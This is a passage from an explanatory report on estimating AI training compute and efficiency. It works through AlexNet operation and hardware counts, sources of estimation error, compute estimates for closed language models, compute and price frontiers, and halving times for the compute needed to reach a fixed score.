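AlexNet is a good test because its paper has the information needed for both methods. The paper doesn't give the number of operations in a forward pass, but readers can calculate it from the layer sizes. The number of multiply-adds (each a multiplication followed by an addition) in a layer is the number of output values times the number of inputs to each one.

| Layer | Output values | Inputs to each | Multiply-adds (millions) |
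|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 105 |
| Convolution 2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 224 |
| Convolution 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 150 |
| Convolution 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 112 |
| Convolution 5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 75 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 |
| Output | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4 |
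| Total | | | 724 |

The designers split the network between two graphics cards, so the second, fourth and fifth convolutions each take input from only half of the previous layer. Someone who overlooks the split will count 1,135 million multiply-adds, which is 57% too many.

Each multiply-add is two operations, so a forward pass takes about 1.45 billion FLOP. With 90 epochs and the full training set of 1.28 million images, operation counting gives

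1.45 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3 × 90 × 1.28 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

Allowing for the cheaper backward pass in the first layer lowers this by about 5%, to 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

For the hardware method, the missing input is the card's peak speed. A GTX 580 has 512 cores that run at 1.544 billion cycles a second, and each core can do one multiply-add per cycle. That makes 512 × 1.544 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 ≈ 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so the estimate is

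475,200 × 2 × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

Using five days instead gives 4.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and six days gives 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

The two methods agree closely, partly because of the choice of 0.3. The hardware estimate rises to 6.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> with the 0.4 that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for models of this kind, and to 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> with the top of Hobbhahn's usual range. For AlexNet, the operation count is more reliable because all its inputs are known. It implies that the cards ran at about a third of their peak speed. That is plausible, so the hardware estimate is a useful check against large mistakes.

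### Why two published figures disagree

Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, in line with both estimates. Hernandez and Brown put it at 3.1 teraflop/s-days. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, so their figure is 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, a little over half of Erdil and Besiroglu's.

The gap comes from the forward pass, for which Hernandez and Brown used 0.77 billion operations. That is close to the 724 million multiply-adds in the table above and about half of the FLOP, so their software evidently counted a multiply-add as one operation. The number of epochs can't explain the gap, because they also used 90, along with 1.28 million images. The same difference in convention explains two of the three conflicting AlexNet figures in the pruning literature, 724 million and 1.5 billion.

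Doubling their figure gives 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, 13% more than Erdil and Besiroglu's 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The difference probably comes from details, such as Hernandez and Brown retraining a later version of AlexNet with somewhat different layers. The calculation above gives exactly 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> if the training set is 1.2 million images, the rounded figure in the AlexNet paper, instead of 1.28 million.

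Counting a multiply-add as one operation or two does not change Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold efficiency gain, because they counted the same way for every network. Combining figures from different sources can change the result. Dividing Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for AlexNet by Hernandez and Brown's figure for the smallest EfficientNet, their most efficient network (6.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations), gives a 78-fold gain. Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations when they state peak speeds, so a table that uses the hardware method for some rows should count it as two in every row.

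The appendix to Hernandez and Brown's paper lists AlexNet at 266.1 in a column headed "teraflop/s-days", but the numbers in that column only make sense in units of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. Anyone who trusted the heading would overstate every network's compute by a factor of 86. The formula below the column also omits the factor of 3 that the numbers include. Recalculating one row from its inputs reveals both mistakes.

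### Other sources of error

The inputs for AlexNet are known to within a few per cent. The inputs for most other entries in a tally are less certain, and the biggest errors come from parts of the training that the compiler doesn't know about. The table gives an example of each common error, with its calculated size.

| Source of error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported epochs | Assuming 90 when the authors trained for 300 | 3.3 times too low |
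| Image crops | Assuming crops 224 pixels wide when they were 384 | About 2.9 times too low |
| Pretraining | Leaving out equally many epochs on 300 million outside images | About 235 times too low |
| Teacher model | Leaving out a teacher as expensive as the final model | 2 times too low |
| Several networks | Counting one of the seven behind an averaged score | At least 7 times too low |
| Discarded runs | Counting only the last of 50 similar runs | 50 times too low as a measure of total cost |
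| Number format | Using the V100's 32-bit speed for 16-bit training | 8 times too low |
| Chips and cores | Giving each core of a two-core chip the whole chip's speed | 2 times too high |

If a paper doesn't report the number of epochs, it may report the number of training steps and the batch size (the number of images in each step). Multiplying the two and dividing by the number of images in the training set gives the number of epochs. For example, 450,000 steps with 256 images each make 90 epochs on ImageNet.

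A compute estimate based on the correct number of epochs can still overstate how much a method needs, because many teams train longer than necessary. In Hernandez and Brown's rerun, AlexNet reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If the original team had stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain since AlexNet would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

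A convolutional network repeats its calculations across the image, so its compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. AlexNet trained on crops 224 pixels wide, taken from images 256 pixels wide, and using the larger size would raise the estimate by about 31%. Some papers average a network's predictions over ten crops of each test image. Testing then takes ten times as much compute and the score may rise, but the training compute doesn't change.

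Leaving out pretraining causes the largest errors in the table. Suppose a network is trained for ten passes over 300 million outside images, then ten passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million. ImageNet accounts for less than half a per cent of the training. A paper may describe the ImageNet stage in detail but give few details of the earlier one, especially if the authors started from someone else's trained network. The information needed to estimate the pretraining compute is then in another paper, and the compiler has to add that compute to the total.

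Teacher models are easy to overlook for the same reason. NoisyStudent, a record-setting ImageNet network from 2019, learned partly from labels that a teacher network assigned to outside images. Labelling an image takes one forward pass, which is about a third of the compute needed to train on it once, and training the teacher takes additional compute. Thompson and colleagues put NoisyStudent's training at about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for six days. The compiler needs to find out whether the six days include the teacher's compute before using such a figure.

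Whether training compute includes discarded runs is partly a question of definition. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, which leaves out any search for a good architecture or good settings. Few papers report how many runs came before the published one, so a tally can usually compare only final runs, and its column heading should make that clear.

Some early systems used integer arithmetic and so performed no floating-point operations. Estimates for these systems usually count each integer addition or multiplication as one operation. No exact conversion exists, because an operation on small integers takes less circuitry than one on 32-bit floating-point numbers. The choice of conversion matters for comparisons that go back decades but hardly at all for ImageNet networks since 2012.

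### How far to trust an estimate

Compute figures in a tally come from five kinds of source: the developer's own total, an operation count, a hardware estimate, a comparison with a similar model, and an inference from benchmark scores. The developer's total is usually the best, but it may itself be a hardware estimate based on an unusual assumption, as in the Transformer paper.

Because the inputs multiply, the uncertainty is best expressed as a factor. If each input could be off by a factor *f<sub>i</sub>* and the errors are independent, the combined factor is approximately

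*f* = exp( √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (ln *f<sub>i</sub>*)² ) ).

Suppose a paper leaves the training time uncertain by a factor of 1.2, the utilisation by 1.6 and the number of chips by 2. The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.4. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.8, which is too pessimistic because the three inputs are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction. If the number format is also unknown and could change the peak speed by a factor of 8, the combined uncertainty rises to a factor of about 9.5.

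Epoch AI's confidence labels fit this approach because their limits (factors of about 3, 10 and 31) are half a power of ten apart. The estimate in the last example would be "confident" if the paper stated the number format and only just "likely" if it didn't. For an estimate of 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, "speculative" covers the range from 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. An error that large can change whether a method appears to be on the frontier.

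The formula for combining errors doesn't cover mistakes that many rows share. If a compiler assumes a utilisation of 0.3 everywhere and the true average is 0.4, the hardware estimates are a quarter too low on average. This doesn't bias comparisons among those rows, but it does bias comparisons with rows estimated by counting operations. Using both methods wherever a paper allows it is therefore worthwhile, because a consistent difference between their estimates reveals the shared error.

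### Inferring compute from the scores

When neither method is possible, one can infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. If older models needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain score, a new model with the same score presumably used about as much. The estimate may be good enough for a rough list of the largest models, but it can't be used to measure how scores depend on compute, because it already assumes a relationship between the two.

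A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let *y* be a model's score in log-odds, *C* its training compute and *t* the number of years since the older models, and suppose that

*y* = *a* + *b* ln *C* + *g t*,

where *b* is the benefit of more compute and *g* the yearly benefit of better methods. A compiler who fits the older models, for which *t* is 0, knows *a* and *b*. Solving the older models' equation for the new model's compute gives

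ln *Ĉ* = (*y* − *a*) / *b* = ln *C* + (*g*/*b*) *t*.

The estimate *Ĉ* is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods since the base year. It therefore overstates training compute by that factor.

For example, suppose older models score 50% with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds, so they score 73% with 10<sup>23</sup> and 88% with 10<sup>24</sup>. A new model scores 88% with only 10<sup>23</sup> because its methods are ten times as efficient. The compiler infers 10<sup>24</sup> from the score, which puts the new model on the older models' trend line. Anyone who analyses the tally will conclude that the improvement came entirely from compute. Rows like this also make the link between compute and scores look tighter than it is, because they have no scatter around the line.

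The error can be large for language models, because their scores depend a lot on what happens after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. Someone estimating compute from these scores would have assumed that the higher-scoring models had much larger pretraining runs.

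Estimating compute from a similar model has the same problem if "similar" means that the two models have similar scores. Using a model of similar size, price or number of chips is safer. Rows with compute inferred from scores can stay in the tally if they are clearly labeled, but they must be left out of any analysis that uses compute to explain scores.

### Closed models

A careful reader can work out most of the missing numbers for the classic ImageNet models. But developers of the leading language models often don't publish the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the hardware. Both methods still work in principle, but outsiders have to guess the inputs from clues such as prices, company spending and the number of chips a developer could have used.

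These guesses can be far off. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a correction by a writer whom Anthropic had contacted. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a rough check, if training cost $30 million and an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip cost $2, Anthropic paid for 15 million chip-hours. With a 16-bit peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 0.4, that comes to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The rental price and utilisation are assumptions, but they would have to be off by a combined factor of nearly five to bring the total to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

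On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and points to a clarification that the 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes training after pretraining.

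In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who has published many estimates of this kind, explained the probable error in an earlier guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the Opus 4 series. The table compares the assumptions behind that guess with Nesov's new ones. The totals use the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
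| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The total falls by a factor of about four. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two. The smaller model accounts for the other factor of two, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. The hardware figures are consistent with this drop, since half as many chips, each running at half the speed in the 16-bit format, do a quarter of the work in the same time.

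Both sets of assumptions are consistent, so agreement between two methods is weak evidence when the inputs to both are guesses. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices, which required further guesses about profit margins and how efficiently the chips ran when serving customers. The revised figure isn't independent evidence either, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the disclosure.

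An estimate that is four times too high would still count as "likely" on Epoch AI's scale. Public estimates typically erred in the same direction, which is a more serious problem. Random errors partly cancel out over many models, but a shared overestimate of recent models' compute does not, and it makes methods appear to improve more slowly than they do.

The disclosure doesn't provide an entry for any particular model, because it covers "most" models without saying which. Nesov reads it as consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and guesses about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5.0. If a model is known to be below the limit, the right entry is "less than 10<sup>26</sup>" rather than 10<sup>26</sup>, which is an upper bound and probably a bad estimate, since many of the models used considerably less.

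A single total also doesn't show how a developer divided the compute between pretraining and reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, yet it improved the results far more per operation. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year. Recording the two stages in separate columns would let later analysts tell them apart.

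Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both build new releases by continuing the pretraining of existing models instead of starting from scratch. The compute for such a release should include the earlier training, just as an ImageNet network's total should include its pretraining on outside images. But if the tally also lists the earlier release, adding up the totals counts the shared training twice.

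Developers could answer most of these questions in a sentence. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asks researchers to state their compute consistently and offers a calculator to help. A compute total is most useful if it comes with the number format, the way of counting multiply-adds and the training stages it covers.

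## Finding the frontier of methods

With a score and a compute figure for each method, the compiler can find the frontier, which is the set of methods that score best for the compute they use. It always includes the method that reached the record score with the least compute, but it also includes methods that scored lower and needed less compute.

To define it exactly, let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the training compute of method *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* its score. Method *j* dominates method *i* if

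*C<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *C<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *s<sub>i</sub>*,

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. There is no need to compare every pair:

1. Sort the methods by compute, from least to most. If two used the same amount, put the higher score first.
2. Keep the first method on the list.
3. Go down the list and keep each method that scores higher than all the methods above it.

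The compiler finds the frontier the same way as the record curve, but with compute in place of the date. If two methods tie on both score and compute, neither dominates the other, so both stay. To find the frontier as it stood in 2019, for example, the compiler uses only the methods published by then. Only the order of the scores matters, so the frontier has the same members on a percentage scale as on a log-odds scale.

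### An example with five methods

This example uses invented numbers, with compute in units of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

| Method | Compute | Accuracy | Best accuracy among cheaper methods | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | none | yes |
| B | 3 | 74% | 70% | yes |
| C | 4 | 73% | 74% | no |
| D | 10 | 78% | 74% | yes |
| E | 30 | 78% | 78% | no |

The frontier is A, B and D. C is off it because B scores higher with less compute, and E is off it because D gets the same score with a third of the compute. E's exclusion depends on rounding. If the unrounded scores were 78.0% for D and 78.1% for E, both would be on the frontier, even though E uses three times as much compute to score a tenth of a percentage point higher.

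It is therefore useful to record each method's distance from the frontier as well as whether it is on it. C misses the frontier by much less than E does. B beats C's score with 3 units of compute, so C used 1.3 times as much as the best alternative, while E used 3 times as much.

Near misses matter because compute figures are often wrong. Suppose the compiler overestimated C's compute threefold, perhaps by assuming the wrong peak speed for the chips. C's true compute is then 4/3, or about 1.3 units, and the sorted list runs A, C, B, D, E. C's 73% beats A's 70%, so the frontier becomes A, C, B and D. An overestimate of slightly more than a third would have been enough, because C's true compute would then be below B's 3 units.

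### Membership as a probability

Because the compute figures are uncertain, it is better to give each method a probability of being on the frontier than a yes or no. The compiler replaces every compute figure with a random one from within its error band, finds the frontier, and repeats this a few thousand times. A method's probability is the share of repetitions in which it is on the frontier.

Compute errors are factors, so the random draws should be made on a logarithmic scale. If a figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.67. With independent errors of that size, the five methods get these probabilities:

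| Method | On the frontier by the point estimates? | Probability of being on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 83% |
| B | yes | 90% |
| C | no | 36% |
| D | yes | 88% |
| E | no | 12% |

The probabilities for D and E add up to 100% because the two have the same score, so in each draw only the cheaper of the two is on the frontier.

An error that all the rows share, such as a wrong figure for chip utilisation, doesn't change which methods are on the frontier, so only the error that differs from row to row should vary independently. If the test is small, the scores need redrawing too. The one-point gap between B and C would be more than three standard errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond it could easily be due to chance.

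The frontier is biased towards methods whose compute has been underestimated, and the redraws don't correct for this. Suppose ten methods have the same score and the same true compute, and each compute estimate has the error described above. Only the method with the lowest estimate will be on the frontier, and that estimate will typically be a little over a third of the true figure. The compiler should therefore recheck the compute of every method on the frontier, as well as every score that sets a record.

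### Runs that nobody published

Even if every reported figure is accurate, a frontier built from published results usually understates what existing methods can do. Most researchers want high scores, so they rarely publish runs that use little compute.

Retuning an existing method can move the frontier, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found for programs that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. Rainbow, a method from 2017, was initially absent from the short-training end of the frontier. In 2019, researchers changed its settings to suit short training, and it then needed less than a tenth as much play to reach the same performance. Two retuned versions took over the short-training end of that year's frontier. The jump came from increased interest in short training, though on a chart it looks like a burst of invention.

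Few papers report a method at several sizes, which leaves a related gap. If D's developers had also trained a version with 4 units of compute, it might have scored 76% and belonged on the frontier. Without that run, the frontier is flat from 3 to 10 units, and the chart doesn't show whether a better score requires 10. Plots of the score during training can fill some of these gaps, because each point pairs a score with the compute used so far. But they tend to understate what a short run could achieve, because the developers chose their settings for the full run.

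A single developer's models can also make up a whole stretch of the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 14–18% of the differences in performance between language models to the developer. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. The advantage may come from better data, a good teacher model or skilled engineering, and other developers may not be able to copy it. A simple check is to remove one developer at a time and find the frontier again. If a stretch drops a long way without one developer's models, it shows what that developer can do but is little evidence of what the rest of the field can do.

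### Observed and fitted frontiers

Every point on the observed frontier described so far is a method that somebody trained. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve, which fills the gaps but includes points where no model exists.

Erdil and Besiroglu plotted frontiers for matching well-known ImageNet models in different years. They warn in the caption that the curves are predictions from their statistical model and may go beyond the range in which it is valid. The model will predict a score even for a network that trains on far more images than it performs operations, which is impossible because processing an image takes at least one operation. The observed frontier shows what researchers had achieved by a certain year, while the fitted one shows what they could have achieved if the model is right.

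Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted frontiers directly to the scores of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They chose not to use the highest score at each level of compute, because outliers were common in every family of models. They estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, using the S-shaped curve

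*q*(*z*) = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *L* / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *βz*)</sup>),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, *y*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest level of the curve, *L* is its height, and *a* and *β* set its position and steepness. To make the curve run near the top of the points, the fit penalises errors unequally. A model one point above the curve costs 0.98 and a model one point below costs 0.02, so the best compromise leaves about 2% of the models above. For 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the fitted frontier is at 54% on MATH Level 5, 42% on GPQA and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

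Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a curve fitted to one period's models held for the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, since it would allow 4% of models above the curve, twice the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The curve for MATH Level 5 kept moving up, so a frontier fitted to older models was soon too low.

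A fitted frontier of this kind also depends on which models people submit. If 100 models share a level of compute, about two lie above the curve. Adding 100 weak models allows about four to lie above it, so the curve falls even though no model has become worse. Adding a row can't lower an observed frontier, but a single wrong row can raise it, while the 98% curve would barely move. The fitted version is more useful for planning a training run, and Zhang and colleagues recommend theirs as a cautious guide to what a given budget can achieve. They note that the true limit could be higher if the data contain too few models from an unusually good family.

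### When two frontiers cross

To compare families of methods, such as two network designs, the compiler finds a frontier for each family separately. If one frontier lies above the other everywhere, its family is better. But the frontiers often cross, as in this invented example.

| Training compute | Older family | Newer family |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 60% | 50% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 66% | 66% |
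| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 72% | 82% |

The older family gains 3 points for each tenfold increase in compute and the newer one gains 8. To reach 60%, the newer family needs about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 18 times as much as the older one. To reach 72%, it needs about 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, one-eighteenth as much as the older one needs. The newer design would therefore look like a step backwards in a ranking based on the compute needed to reach 60%, and like a large advance in one based on 72%.

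Erdil and Besiroglu compare these crossings to those between ordinary computer algorithms. A program that takes 1,000 × *N* steps to process *N* items is slower than one that takes *N*<sup>2</sup> steps if there are fewer than 1,000 items, and faster if there are more. Similarly, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that older language model designs can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scale. The Transformer's advantage appears only with more compute, so researchers with 1990s budgets might have had good reason to reject it.

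The most informative way to compare the families is therefore to report the compute at which their frontiers cross and which family is ahead on each side. Errors in the compute figures make the crossing point uncertain, and the redraws described above give a range for it. Often the older family has no large models because people stopped working on it. Its frontier then ends before any crossing, so claims about how it would have done at a larger scale depend on a fitted curve.

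### Counting training samples

The same method works with other resources in place of training compute. Dorner used the number of samples, which in Atari games are frames of play. Samples matter in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions. They are easy to collect in simulated games, but a robot learning in the real world collects them slowly and can break.

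Dorner used the training curves in published papers to find how many frames each method needed to first reach the score of DQN, a well-known method from 2015. The score was the median over 57 games, measured relative to human players. The fewest frames any method needed to reach that score halved about every 11 months. When the target was the score of a later, stronger method, the halving time was between 10 and 18 months.

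The frontier of frames against score did not move evenly. It barely changed in 2016. In 2018 it extended to much larger numbers of frames, as researchers began to run many copies of a game in parallel, and in 2019 the retuned Rainbow raised its low end. The largest projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to about 48 years. (The paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at 60 a second take 38.6 days.)

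A curve of record scores would have mixed the effect of those extra frames with the effect of better methods. The record score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months among programs limited to 200 million. Dorner takes this to mean that roughly half the progress came from using more frames, though both trends were fitted to few records.

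Reading results off published curves adds errors. A fluctuating curve may touch the target score by luck before the program can reach it reliably. DQN's training curve also fell further short of its reported best score than most other methods' curves, which may make later progress look larger. If one outlier sets a record too low for anyone to beat, the trend can stall for years.

A method on the sample frontier may not be on the compute frontier. Rainbow's new settings saved frames by updating the network more often for each frame, and one of the retuned versions used 32 times as much compute per frame. With a tenth of the frames, it used about three times as much compute in total. If both samples and compute matter, the compiler can treat them as separate axes and drop a method only if another is at least as good on samples, compute and score, and better on at least one. Each added axis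 lets more methods stay, so a frontier with many axes may exclude almost nothing. Collections that list a second measure beside accuracy make such comparisons easier. For example, Niels Rogge's revival of Papers With Code now shows speed in frames per second next to accuracy for object detection.

### Counting the price of a run

Outsiders often know what a language model costs to use even when they don't know what it cost to train. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used these prices to build a frontier of benchmark score against the price of running the benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI, by the lowest price per token on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models and their prices. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, and a model got a new row in the data each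 time its price changed.

They kept the rows that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how fast the price fell at a constant score. The table compares this rate with the rate for all rows. AIME here is a set of problems in the style of a US school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier rows (90% interval) | Yearly fall, all rows (90% interval) |
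|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5), 53 rows | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8), 135 rows |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9), 42 rows | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2), 109 rows |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2), 13 rows | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9), 21 rows |

The programming benchmark has so few rows that its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall. On every benchmark, prices fell faster among frontier rows than among all rows. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed. The way frontier rows are selected probably contributes too, since a new model with an old score can join the frontier only if it is cheaper. The gap is widest for open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 4.6-fold a year among frontier rows but only 1.2-fold among all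 rows, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. The frontier figure is the right one for a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that is good enough, but it is a poor guide to how much cheaper the typical new model is.

Different families of models also lead on different parts of this price frontier. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the frontier at low and middle prices, and closed models made up most of it at the top. Among the open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models did best at moderate and high cost, while dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were the cheapest way to get low scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert needs a minimum size to be useful, but caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

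Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy into one number, the expected cost of a correct answer. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a correct answer costs *c*/*p*. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 20% of the time costs 5 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 10 cents and is right 80% of the time costs 12.5 cents. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that checking an answer costs nothing. By this measure, small models were cheapest for basic arithmetic problems, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems.

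More recent data show an even faster fall in price. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year (1/0.53<sup>4</sup> ≈ 13). In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

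In the summary's main example, the price fell faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less, a fall of roughly 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall fastest when a score has just been reached, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Observed prices also move in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

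Estimates of how fast prices fall depend heavily on the unit of price. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Reasoning models use many more tokens per question, so if the price per token falls tenfold while a model uses five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their figures are lower. They also found that the price of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The frontier was getting cheaper at every score already reached, while new records extended it to higher prices.

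Prices fall much more slowly in an index of the whole market than at the frontier. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, in 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

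Zhu also left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly price decline changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size. Since the frontier depends only on the order of the scores, a correction like this would barely change which models are on it. The rate of price decline at constant quality also depends on the distances between scores, which are much harder to measure.

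## Measuring how much less compute a fixed score needs over time

A frontier gives the cheapest method for each score on one date. To see how fast methods improve, the compiler can fix a single score and follow the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. The threshold method has four steps:

1. Pick a score that an early method reached, and note its training compute, *C*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Go through the later methods in date order and keep each one that reached the score with less compute than any before it.
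3. Divide *C*<sub>0</sub> by the compute of the last method kept, *C*<sub>1</sub>. The result is the efficiency gain.
4. Convert the gain into a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for the score falls by half.

If the first and last methods appeared *T* months apart, the halving time in months is

*H* = *T* / log<sub>2</sub>(*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*<sub>1</sub>).

If the compute needed for a fixed score falls eightfold over 36 months, it has halved three times, so the halving time is 12 months. A halving time of *H* months corresponds to a gain of 2<sup>12/*H*</sup> per year. If several methods set records during the period, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their compute over time uses all of them, so the estimate depends less on the first and last.

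Papers usually report only a network's final score and the compute used for the whole training run. If the network ends far above the fixed score, that compute figure overstates how much it needed to reach the fixed score, because it passed that score partway through training. Training curves or a rerun show when it did.

### The 44-fold gain on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown got around this by rerunning the networks, mostly with the suggested settings from PyTorch, a popular programming library. They trained each network for 90 epochs but counted compute only up to the first epoch in which it matched their AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. The table lists the networks that set a record for low compute. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list that Hernandez and Brown opened alongside the paper.

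| Network | Date | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | Total gain | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
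| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

The total is the product of the last two columns. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but reached the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed more epochs than GoogLeNet, but it used far fewer operations per image, which offset the extra epochs.

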